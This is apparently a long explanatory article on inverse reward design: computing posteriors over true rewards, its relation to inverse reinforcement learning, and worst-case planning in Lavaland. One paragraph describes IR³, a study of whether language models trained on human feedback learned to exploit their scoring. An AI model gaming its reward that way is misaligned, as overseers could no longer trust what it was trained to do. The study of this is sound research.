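Mindermann and colleagues did all the planning before inference. For their experiments on choosing questions, they drew a pool of 100 proxies, planned with each and stored samples of the resulting trajectories. They also fixed the list of candidate true rewards in advance, usually a million of them. After each answer from the designer, the agent only has to score the stored trajectories and update the probability of each candidate.

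Enumerating the candidate rewards gives the exact posterior over them, without the random error of MCMC. When a question offers only a few rewards, the normalising constant is also exact because it sums over only those rewards. Using a small pool of candidates loses little because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The agent can also change β or the prior without planning again.

Ordinary inverse reward design is harder to compute this way because the designer chooses from every available proxy. To compare it with their own method, Mindermann and colleagues cut the list to 10,000 rewards and used them as both proxies and candidates. This requires scoring 100 million pairs, and using a million of each would require scoring a trillion.

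A fixed list also covers the possible rewards thinly. The paper's rewards had 20 weights, so a list of a million candidates (roughly 2²⁰) could cover every combination of only about two values per weight. The simulations avoided this problem because the true reward always came from the same space as the candidates. A real designer's preferences would almost certainly fall between the listed ones, and the agent would have to rely on a nearby candidate leading to similar behaviour.

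The stored behaviours are also specific to one training environment. If Alice adds gravel to her map, her robot has to plan with every proxy again. Mindermann and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with questions in which the designer sets a few weights while the others stay fixed. The agent searches for the most informative values of the fixed weights, so it can't rely on the pool and has to plan during the search. This took a few seconds per question in their small environments on one graphics processor.

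### Rewards the agent cannot represent

Even an exact posterior covers only the rewards that the agent considers, which in the 2017 paper are all weighted sums of features. This can be restrictive when the robot observes terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, a case the paper warns about. In the paper's pictures, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, so any weighted sum that penalises both lava and grass must also penalise the target. If lava is worth −10 and grass −4, for example, the target is worth −14.

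The designer can fix this example by adding the product of red and green as a feature with a weight of 34. The target is then worth −10 − 4 + 34 = 20, and lava and grass keep their values. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, but the designer has to think of the right feature to add.

The agent can learn interactions between features even if the designer never writes them into a reward. In the 2018 experiment with hundreds of such interactions, the simulated designer answered questions about simple weighted sums. This worked because the likelihood depends on a proxy reward only through the behaviour it produces, and a candidate for the true reward can score that behaviour in any way.

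The agent does have to store more information about the behaviour. Suppose a proxy makes the robot cross two squares of mud half the time and none otherwise, for an average of one. If the reward drops by one point per square, the agent needs only the average. If the designer barely minds one square but knows that the robot will get stuck on a second, the agent also needs to know how often the robot crosses two. Mindermann and colleagues stored whole trajectories, which can be scored under either reward.

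They also suggest using neural networks as candidate rewards. The networks would share every layer except the last, so each candidate would still be a list of weights on common features. Their agent planned with an average of the candidates' weights, which requires common features. They did not test this suggestion, and they say that inference in more complex spaces will be challenging.

### Attempts to scale up

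In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified planning as the bottleneck. They proposed agent models that plan only approximately or use meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can solve new ones quickly. In his 2021 dissertation, Hadfield-Menell still listed speeding up the calculation with learning as future work. He considered the sampling method feasible in environments where inverse reinforcement learning runs efficiently.

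At least one attempt to scale up inverse reward design, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, ran into trouble. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2018 paper, wrote in a comment on Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that the project had "proved challenging to get working". He did not say why, so the obstacle could have been planning, the choice of candidates or ordinary engineering.

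Newer methods of Bayesian inference could help with part of the problem. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, review several of them. One is *variational inference*, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The agent chooses a simple family of distributions q, such as bell curves, and adjusts q to be as close as possible to the posterior. For a designed reward, it would maximise

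E[log P(w̃ | w, M̃)] − KL(q ‖ P(w)),

where the average is over candidates w drawn from q. The first term favours candidates that explain the proxy, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps q close to the prior.

The log-likelihood in the first term is β w·φ̃ − log Z̃(w), so it still contains the normalising constant. If the agent has stored the behaviours of N proxies, it can estimate this constant and how it changes with w without any more planning. It could then search over continuous weights instead of a list of a million candidates. But it would still have to plan with the N proxies first, and adding each candidate's own best behaviour would require planning during the search.

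The simplest form of variational inference, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the classical choice, would also be risky here because it treats every weight as independent. For example, the robot whose camera registers green and whose wheel sensor registers soft ground has learned only that the two weights add up to about −4. If its prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, and the sum is known to within 0.3, the correct posterior for the softness weight is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so mud could be harmless or very bad. The best independent approximation has the same centre but a standard deviation of only 0.3. The robot would assign high probability to mud being worth about −2 points per square, although it has never seen any. A family of distributions that can represent correlations between weights would avoid this error,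 but it would have more parameters to fit.

Zhou and colleagues also cover *Bayesian optimisation*, which looks for the best value of a function that is slow to evaluate, in as few evaluations as possible. An agent could use it to choose which proxies to plan with, favouring those likely to contribute most to the sum. The 2017 and 2018 papers use neither technique, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tried them on a reward written by a designer.

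## How it relates to inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward people are pursuing from what they do. If Alice had walked the dirt path herself instead of writing a reward, her robot could have used this method to infer much the same thing about grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took much of their mathematics from inverse reinforcement learning, and one of their two ways of computing the posterior turns a written reward into imaginary demonstrations.

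### Learning a reward from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to study the problem in machine learning, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour that the observer assumes is optimal and infers a reward function that would make it optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's two reasons for wanting a reward function: to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that succeed in a particular domain. A reward is also a shorter description of a task than a list of actions, and it can carry over to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates this with an expert's routes through a city. If a road closes, an agent that knows which features of a route the expert cares about can plan another, while an agent that copies the expert's turns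 has little information to guide it.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour score higher than the alternatives by as much as possible.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. Their likelihood for seeing an expert take action a in state s is

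P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Z.

Here Q* is the total discounted reward, under R, of taking that action and then acting optimally. The parameter α plays the same role as β and sets how reliably the expert chooses good actions. The method multiplies the likelihoods of all the observed actions, then multiplies the result by a prior.

Ramachandran and Amir's paper mishandles the constant Z. For the formula to give a probability, Z has to be the sum of the scores of the actions the expert could have taken, so it depends on the reward. They combine it with the constant from Bayes' rule and then drop both. If Alice demonstrated route B on the small map, their printed posterior would give all six candidates the same score, because route B earns −5 under each of them, and the robot would learn nothing about grass. Jeon and colleagues, who describe Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in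 their own notation, keep the sum.

The version that matters most for inverse reward design is from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assign probabilities to whole paths:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′)), summed over every trajectory ξ′.

They derive this formula by looking for a distribution over paths that has the same average features as the demonstrations, while assuming as little else as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this distribution as their agent model, which describes how a designer expects the robot to behave.

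Scoring whole paths instead of single actions leads to different probabilities when routes branch. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from one place to another, two of which share their first step. The path model assigns each path a third of the probability. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the second, so the path with its own first step gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

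They tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The learner had to infer the weight drivers gave to each of 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and then predict 7,403 trips that were not in its training data. The most likely route under the path model matched 78.8 percent of the distance the drivers travelled, compared with 77.3 percent for the action model and 72.4 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route.

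### The two likelihoods side by side

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design both infer the true reward from a person's choice. The choice is a behavior in inverse reinforcement learning and a written reward function in inverse reward design. For each candidate true reward, both methods give the choice a score that rises with the true reward it leads to, then divide by the sum of the scores of all the options to get the probability that the person would make that choice.

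| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | A trajectory ξ | A proxy reward w̃ |
| What the person chose from | Every trajectory in the environment | Every proxy they could have written |
| Score of the choice | exp(β w·φ(ξ)) | exp(β w·φ̃(w̃)) |
| Normalising constant | Sum of this score over trajectories | Sum of this score over proxies |

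Inverse reward design needs an extra step compared with inverse reinforcement learning, because a list of reward weights can be evaluated only through the behavior it produces. The agent has to work out what it would do under each proxy reward, which is why the method requires an agent model and so much planning.

The two methods can also infer different rewards. Suppose a passer-by watches Alice's literal robot drive across the lava and applies inverse reinforcement learning to its behavior. The passer-by will correctly conclude that the robot's reward does not penalize lava, even though Alice wants the robot to avoid it.

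*IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human feedback, to find out what reward explains the change in their behaviour and whether they have learned to exploit the scoring. It trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's response from among several produced by the model before that training. The normalising constant cancels in this comparison, so the method doesn't need to compute it. The resulting reward describes what training rewarded in practice, while inverse reward design tries to infer what the person who set up the reward wanted.

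### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

The constant Z̃(w) in inverse reward design sums over proxies, and the agent usually has to estimate it from a random sample. For their second approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace it with the sum over trajectories, raised to the power β:

P̂(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)^β] × P(w).

To see what this means, suppose a person gives n independent demonstrations with average features f. Under the path model, their combined likelihood is

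exp(n w·f) / Z(w)ⁿ.

This is the approximation with n in place of β and f in place of φ̃. The agent plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment and records the average features of the resulting behaviour. It then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations with those features. β is larger when the agent trusts her more as a designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are not surprised that this works, since their main point is that a proxy is a statement about what behaviour is good in training.

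Ziebart and colleagues show how to compute the sum over trajectories without listing them. This sum looks harder to compute than the one it replaces, because a 10×10 grid with four moves and 20 time steps has about a trillion sequences of moves. But their algorithm works backwards from the end, keeping one running total per square for all the ways of continuing from there, so it takes about as much work as planning once.

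The agent has to repeat this for each candidate reward. With 10,000 candidates, it solves 10,001 planning problems, including the one for Alice's proxy, compared with 1,001 if it stores the behaviour of 1,000 sampled proxies. The resulting sum has no sampling error, at least where actions have predictable results. Where they don't, Ziebart and colleagues also have to assume that chance has a limited effect on how people behave.

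Both posteriors ignore a constant shift in the training features, by the proposition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for the two together.

### When the approximation agrees

On Alice's small map the two methods agree exactly at β = 1. Three of her six proxies lead to route A and three to route B, so

Z̃(w) = 3 × exp(score of A) + 3 × exp(score of B),

which is three times the sum over the two trajectories. The factor of three is the same for every candidate and cancels. Both methods put the probability of a grass weight of −4 at 89 percent.

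The sum over proxies counts each route once for every proxy that leads to it, while the sum over trajectories counts it only once. Suppose Alice could also have written a grass weight of −1.5, though the robot still considers only −1 and −4 as candidates for what she wants. With −1.5, route A scores −4 and route B scores −5, so the robot would take route A. Six of her nine proxies now lead to A. Under inverse reward design, the posterior on −4 rises to 94 percent, because a designer who didn't mind grass would have had twice as many ways to get the better route. Under the approximation, it stays at 89 percent.

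The exact likelihood is better here only if the robot is right about which rewards Alice could have written, and she may never have thought of −1.5. The robot can work out the possible trajectories from the map, but it has to guess the possible rewards. An agent without a good list of proxy rewards may therefore do as well with the approximation.

The approximation does much worse when the list is short for a reason the agent knows about. If the form Alice fills in has no field for grass, every proxy leads to route A, so the posterior should stay at 50 percent. But the approximation treats route A as a demonstration by someone who walked across the grass when a dirt path was available, so it lowers the probability of −4 to 2 percent.

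The two methods respond differently to β even when the same number of proxies lead to each route. A higher β means a more careful designer making one choice in the original likelihood, but more demonstrations from someone no more careful than before in the approximation. The resulting difference is small for grass weights of −4 and −1. At β = 2, both methods give −4 a posterior probability of about 98 percent, and at β = 0.1 the probabilities are 57 and 55 percent.

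The gap is much larger between two candidates that both favour route B. A weight of −4 makes route A four points worse, and a weight of −2.1 makes it only 0.2 points worse. If these are the only two possibilities, and equally likely at first, the posterior on −4 is:

| β | Inverse reward design | Trajectory approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% |
| 5 | 58% | 95% |
| 20 | 50% | over 99.99% |

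A very careful designer would pick a proxy for route B under either weight, so the robot can't tell from her choice which weight she has in mind. Someone who often makes mistakes but still takes route B twenty times in a row probably strongly dislikes grass. Under the approximation, the robot draws that same conclusion about Alice from a reward she wrote only once.

These figures assume a robot that always takes the best route. With the noisier agent model of the 2017 paper, the approximation has a different bias. Ziebart and colleagues show that their likelihood is highest when the behaviour predicted by w has the same average features as the demonstrations. The imaginary demonstrations come from a robot following Alice's proxy, so her proxy matches their average features exactly. No candidate can have a higher likelihood, although candidates that differ from her proxy only in the lava weight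 will tie with it.

With a high β and a prior that allows other grass weights, the agent becomes nearly certain that route A is exactly four points worse than route B, as Alice's weights imply, even though she only needed route A to be worse. Under the approximation, the agent therefore interprets her weights fairly literally on the terrain she tested while remaining uncertain about other terrain.

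### Writing a reward or giving a demonstration

A person can write a reward for a task they cannot perform. Ratner and colleagues point out that someone may recognise good behaviour in a complex situation without being able to demonstrate it. For example, a designer who wants a seven-jointed robot arm to keep clear of a vase can penalise the arm for coming close and watch what it does, without having to steer all seven joints. Gleave and Toyer (2022) similarly point out that in programming it is often easier to specify what a task is for than to spell out the steps.

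A written reward also removes one source of error. Any method that learns from demonstrations needs a model of how people turn their preferences into actions, and Skalse and Abate stress how complicated that relationship is. In inverse reward design, the robot itself turns the reward into behaviour by planning, which it can simulate. If Alice walks slowly because her knee hurts, her demonstration may mislead the robot, but her knee doesn't affect what the robot does with her proxy. The robot still needs a model of how she chooses between proxies.

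Written rewards are also easier to correct. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons still need curated data and are hard to fix when they are wrong. Alice can open a file and change a −3 to a −5. Some of this advantage disappears once the robot stops assuming that her numbers are exactly what she wants, because changing a weight then affects its beliefs only if the change would alter its behaviour in training.

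Giving demonstrations, though, is easier than writing a reward. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers just did their jobs, and probably none of them could have written sensible weights for 22 features of a road. Booth and colleagues found that even people trained in reinforcement learning often write bad rewards for a four-state problem.

People also act in places that a designer would not think to include. Suppose Alice never tests a reward on the second map, but has to cross it on foot one day and goes round on eight squares of dirt, avoiding the shortcut over three squares of dirt and two of lava. With β = 1, the probability that lava is worth −10 rises from 33 to 95 percent:

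| True lava weight | Advantage of the lava route | Likelihood of going round | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | +21 | less than 1 in a billion | almost 0 |
| −1 | +3 | 0.047 | 5% |
| −10 | −15 | almost 1 | 95% |

If Alice had written a reward with this map in mind, it could have been just as informative as her walk, so the gain comes from the map rather than the walking. But she would have had to think of lava to put it on a test map, whereas she only had to notice it while walking.

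### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues fit both methods into a wider scheme they call *reward-rational choice*. The robot can interpret anything a person does to guide it as a choice from a set of options. It needs to know what the options were and what robot behaviour each one stands for, a link they call the *grounding*. The person is more likely to choose an option if its behaviour earns more true reward, following the same exponential formula as before.

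| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might give | Any trajectory that obeys it, all equally likely |
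| Proxy reward | Every proxy the designer might write | What the robot does with it in training |

The options Alice chooses from determine what the robot can learn. If she compares two routes that both reach the target, the robot can't tell from her answer whether reaching it matters. If she instead demonstrates a route to the target, the robot can infer that reaching it matters, because she could have stopped halfway.

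In a comparison, the robot knows the options because it presented them. In the other cases, it has to assume what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse inference. But leaving the options implicit avoids having to show the person a huge number of trajectories and ask for the best one.

Every kind of feedback has a likelihood of the same form, so a robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, provided the choices are independent given the true reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A proxy reward that works in two training environments rules out many of them, but some of the rest would bring the arm too close to the person or handle the table wrongly in two new environments.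 They then add an improved version of one trajectory and a comparison between two others. All the remaining sets of weights give the right trajectory in all four environments.

This single example, with feedback that fits a known true reward, shows that the pieces can work together but not how often they would. In a larger simulation, on eight gridworlds with 50 true rewards, the same researchers let the robot choose between asking for demonstrations and asking for comparisons. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. The simulation did not include proxy rewards, but if a proxy works roughly like a few demonstrations in the training environment, we would expect it to be most useful early on as well. Mindermann and colleagues found the same pattern with long and short lists of rewards.

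The type of feedback Alice chooses may be informative too. If she reaches for the off switch when she could have edited the reward, the robot was probably about to do something very bad. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula.

### Does the benefit depend on a written reward?

Given this common structure, one could object that the benefit is not specific to inverse reward design. The method helps Alice's robot with lava because the robot keeps a probability for each possible lava weight, and other methods can do that too. One of them, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, predates inverse reward design by ten years, and Zhou and colleagues count it among the classical combinations of Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning.

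On the small map, with β = 1 and the original six proxies, the robot reaches the same posterior whether Alice demonstrates route B, says she prefers it to route A, or writes her proxy. That posterior gives 89 percent probability to a grass weight of −4 and a third to each lava weight. The robot is uncertain about lava because the map has none, not because of the kind of feedback.

The objection is right about where the caution comes from. The distinctive part of inverse reward design is its likelihood for the reward a designer wrote, which agents normally don't treat as evidence. Designers write rewards anyway, and an agent that takes them literally misses what it could have learned from the setting in which they were written. A company with a working reward function and a record of its tests could use the method without collecting demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues' scheme includes proxy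 rewards because the 2017 paper had already supplied the options and the grounding.

In practice, methods that learn from behaviour often lose the benefit as well. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and then treat it as the true one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. If the behaviour gives no evidence about a feature, its most probable weight under this prior is zero. A robot that learned from Alice's demonstrations in this way would therefore give lava a weight of zero, as Alice did when she forgot about it.

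A robot can be careful without using probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli's rule minimises the worst possible loss using only the set of rewards that fit the feedback, and it works for both demonstrations and comparisons.

Keeping the whole posterior is not enough to keep the robot off the lava either. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent minimizes its expected loss by planning with the average of its candidate rewards. Alice's robot considers three lava weights, and their average is −1, the same as the weight for dirt. If it planned with that average on the second map, it would take the shorter route across the lava, whether it learned from a demonstration or from a written reward.

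## Turning the posterior into cautious behaviour

Averaging the candidate rewards hides how much they differ on lava, so Alice's robot needs a planning rule that accounts for those differences. Suppose the second map has a shortcut across two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour across eight squares of dirt. The three possible lava weights are still equally likely because no training route crossed lava.

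| True lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +8 | 6 | −8 |
| −1 | −3 | −8 |
| −10 | −12 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −12 | −8 |

The shortcut has an expected reward of −3 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. If the robot compares worst cases instead, it takes the detour, because the shortcut could score −12.

Since the rewards are weighted sums, the expected reward of a trajectory is

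E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ).

A robot that maximises expected reward plans with the average weights, which for lava means the prior average of −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that this would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

### Planning for the worst case

Their alternative is to draw a set of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and look for the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them. They tried two versions. One compares whole trajectories:

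ξ* = the trajectory ξ that maximises min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The other takes the worst case separately at each step, where sₜ is the state at step t:

ξ* = the trajectory ξ that maximises Σₜ min over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ).

The per-step version is more cautious because it can use a different sampled reward function at each step. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice, and the robot has drawn two samples. In one, lava is worth −10 and ice +8, and in the other the values are swapped. The whole route scores −2 under both samples, so its worst-case score is −2. The per-step planner takes the worst value for each square, −10, and gets a total of −20, although neither sample gives the route that score.

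The per-step version is also easier to compute. Each square gets its lowest reward from any sample, and an ordinary planner can then use those rewards to choose a path. The worst case for a whole trajectory can't be split into a reward for each square, so that version needs linear programming.

Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot touched lava substantially less often with the per-step planner than with the whole-trajectory planner. They suspect that this is because the robot has only a limited number of samples. The per-step planner needs each type of terrain to be bad in at least one sample, while the whole-trajectory planner needs one sample in which every type is bad. For example, suppose a map has four unfamiliar terrains, the robot draws five samples, and each terrain has an independent one-in-three chance of being worth −10 in each sample.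 There is a 57 percent chance that every terrain is worth −10 in at least one sample, but only a 6 percent chance that all four are worth −10 in the same one.

The number of samples affects how cautious the robot is, as well as how much computing time it needs. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation relates the worst case over a sample to *Value-at-Risk*, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes. The more samples the robot draws, the lower the percentile it plans for. Alice's robot has a 33 percent chance of drawing the −10 weight for lava at least once with one sample, 87 percent with five, and 98 percent with ten.

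Worst-case planning can also protect against a misleading sensor. For the robot with a camera and a wheel sensor, every candidate assigns grass a reward of −4, but the candidates listed earlier assign mud rewards from 0 to −7. A cautious robot would therefore rather cross grass than mud. Similarly, if two sensors' readings for the target always matched in training but lava triggers only one of them, the candidates assign different rewards to the lava but the same reward to the real target, so the cautious robot heads for the real target.

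### Why the worst case needs a reference point

It took Hadfield-Menell a long time, he told Filan, to trace the failure of his first cautious planner to the arbitrary constants in the inferred rewards. The bonus for reaching the target is one such constant, so its size may differ from sample to sample. Suppose the robot draws these three:

| Lava weight | Target bonus | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
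| +8 | 5 | 11 | −3 |
| −1 | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| −10 | 50 | 38 | 42 |
| Worst case | | 11 | −3 |

The whole-trajectory planner now takes the shortcut. The sample with the smallest bonus gives the lowest total for both routes, so the planner compares the routes using only that sample, in which lava happens to be good. The sample in which lava is dangerous has no influence, because its large bonus makes both totals too high to be the minimum.

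Taking the worst case at each step avoids this trap, since it uses the smallest bonus for both routes. But it has the same trouble with a constant added to every square. If the first candidate also took 12 points off each square, its likelihood would stay the same as long as every run lasted the same number of steps. The worst value of dirt would fall to −13 while that of lava stayed at −10, so the planner would choose lava over dirt.

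Hadfield-Menell explained that these constants drift at random during sampling, so a constant's value is unrelated to how plausible the rest of the candidate is. He first suggested that this would spoil expected reward too. Filan objected that the constants shift every option's average by the same amount, and Hadfield-Menell conceded that they probably cancel. In the table, the averages are 22 and 17, so the shortcut is still five points ahead.

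With perfect inference, according to the dissertation, the problem would disappear. If the robot had all nine combinations of lava weight and bonus, the worst case would be −7 for the shortcut and −3 for the detour, and it would choose correctly. With a limited sample, it has to subtract a reference value cᵢ from each candidate before comparing them:

ξ* = the trajectory ξ that maximises min over i of [wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ].

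This removes the arbitrary constants, but the choice of reference point can decide which route the robot takes. If cᵢ is each candidate's value for the detour, the detour scores 0 under all three candidates and the shortcut scores 14, 5 and −4, so the robot takes the detour. If cᵢ is each candidate's value for the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 and the detour scores −14, −5 and 4, so the robot takes the shortcut. The robot chooses the reference option unless another option beats it under every candidate.

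### Choosing what the robot falls back on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points:

- **The initial state.** All candidates give the robot's starting state a value of zero. When the robot is very uncertain about everything else, it stays where it is, or tries to.
- **The training feature counts.** All candidates give a value of zero to the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. When uncertain, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour.
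- **The log normalising constant.** Here cᵢ is the logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) over all the trajectories the robot could take. Subtracting it turns each score into the log-probability that a noisily rational person with weights wᵢ would choose that trajectory.

In the table, subtracting the value of the training route (five squares of dirt and the bonus) cancels the bonuses. The detour then scores −3 under every candidate, and the shortcut scores 11, 2 and −7. The robot takes the detour.

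The log normalising constant also cancels the bonuses, but on this map it sends the whole-trajectory planner across the lava. If lava is worth +8, a person would almost never choose the detour, so the detour's worst log-probability is about −14, compared with about −4 for the shortcut. Like Lazzati and Metelli's rule for minimising the largest loss, this reference point heavily penalises missing a large benefit.

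The researchers tried each reference point with each planner, on one task with a side effect and one with reward hacking. The choice of planner mattered most, but the reference point also mattered substantially, and the training feature counts did best. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route much like its training routes even with lava on the map. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They used this comparison to pick the planner for their main experiment, so that experiment shows how well their best combination performs.

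Hadfield-Menell concluded more generally in the interview that if we want a system to act differently when it is uncertain what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case", because the system lacks the information to work it out. A designer who uses inverse reward design therefore still has to choose a fallback that will be safe in situations she hasn't foreseen, such as the robot meeting lava. Staying put is sensible for a robot in a garden but dangerous for a car on a motorway. Copying the training behaviour works only where the new environment still allows it.

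### The dispute over caution

A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would keep away from a giant pot of gold if the designer had not mentioned gold. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to its goal. A robot that knows nothing about a new terrain has as much reason to think it is a magic carpet as to think it is lava.

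Filan objected that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. By that standard, Alice's robot gives up five points whenever it takes the detour. An investor who turns down a fair bet may still be maximising expected utility, because they may value a second million less than the first. This is the usual defence of avoiding risk, but it doesn't apply to the robot. The candidate rewards are already supposed to measure how much Alice values each outcome, so there is no further reason to discount the good ones.

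Hadfield-Menell replied that caution makes up for an unrealistic prior. He said that he and his colleagues had been lazy in using a bell curve for the reward weights, because real failures can be far worse than a bell curve allows. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely is not enough if extremely good ones become more likely too. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra probability has to go to extremely bad values.

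Suppose there is a small chance that lava is worth −1,000 because it destroys Alice's robot, and the other three weights share the remaining probability equally. Once that chance exceeds about 1 in 200, the detour has the higher *expected* reward, so the robot needs no special caution to choose it. If lava were just as likely to be worth +1,000 as −1,000, the two possibilities would cancel and the robot would go back to the shortcut.

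Amodei and colleagues argue that unplanned effects tend to be harmful, which gives some reason to expect this kind of asymmetry, but Hadfield-Menell did not offer a derivation. He said that caution lets a designer allow for disasters without specifying exactly how likely they are, and that it may be easier to get good behaviour by adjusting the objective than by adjusting the prior. He also compared caution to the ability to switch a system off, since we want both before we have a theory that implies them. Filan suggested a possible link with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them.

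The argument from priors can't justify every cautious choice, though. If the chance of losing the robot is 1 in 1,000, the shortcut has the better expected reward (−4 against −8) even under the corrected prior. Someone who wants the detour anyway must care about the worst case for its own sake. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to carry out tasks safely, uses benchmarks with this structure. The user's request is always harmless, but a hidden state determines whether the actions it requires could do damage. Because the damaging state is rare, a shortcut earns more on average than the careful path, but its worst outcomes are far worse.

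The planner in the 2017 paper is also poorly suited to such rare disasters. If the robot draws 100 samples and a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the disaster will be missing from the samples about nine times out of ten. The robot will then take the shortcut, even though it is supposed to be planning for the worst.

Caution seems to gain little when there are no disasters to avoid. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) inferred rewards from a few short demonstrations in each of 100 random gridworlds, and compared planning for the average candidate reward with planning for the worst tenth of cases. With the most accurate inference method, the cautious plan scored 62.1 in the worst tenth, against 59.9 for the ordinary plan, but lowered expected return by about 4 percent. With a faster, approximate method, it scored 49.7 against 49.0 and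 lowered expected return by about 16 percent. Both gains are smaller than the statistical error. The gridworlds' rewards were drawn from a bell curve, so they included none of the one-sided disasters that would justify caution on Hadfield-Menell's account.

### Caution while the robot is still learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would matter more than caution. A robot can do both by staying cautious until it has the answers. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined the questions from Mindermann and colleagues with a cautious planner. The robot groups the environments it meets after deployment into batches, then picks a question that a simulated person answers separately for each environment in the batch.

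Asking about several environments helped a great deal. With a single environment, performance came close to the best possible after about 50 questions but never reached it. With batches of environments, the robot identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the setup.

Liampas tested two kinds of caution, both applied one state at a time. One took the lowest reward among 10 or 100 samples. The other subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

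average reward − k × variance of the reward across samples,

with k set to 1 or 100. The penalty with k = 1 worked best, both at limiting variance and at preserving reward.

This planner consistently chose routes whose value was more certain than those chosen by a planner that maximised expected reward, but it earned much less true reward while the robot was still unsure. The gap closed only when the robot had almost learned the reward, and by then the ordinary planner was also performing optimally. In another experiment, each batch introduced new features. The robot needed about 40 answers, and while it was very uncertain, the cautious routes had roughly half the variance of the ordinary ones.

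The lower variance is weak evidence of safety, because the planner penalised variance directly. True reward is a more independent measure, and caution reduced it. The questions were also answered by a simulation that knew the true reward, whereas Liampas notes that real people would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights.

Liampas also warns about *blindness to success*, in which a robot values certainty so highly that it ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. With a large enough penalty, it might choose an action it knows is harmful over a better one whose value is uncertain. On Alice's map, the variance of the lava weight is 54, so with k = 1 the shortcut scores −3 − 54 = −57. The robot would cross 56 squares of dirt to avoid the shortcut, although it scores no lower than −12 under any candidate. A worst-case planner would prefer the shortcut once the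 detour was longer than 12 squares.

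## The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated gridworld based on Alice's mistake. A robot receives a reward function whose designer did not consider lava, then must cross a map that contains it. They compared an agent that took the reward literally with two versions of their method and counted how often each drove onto the lava.

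### The maps and the measure

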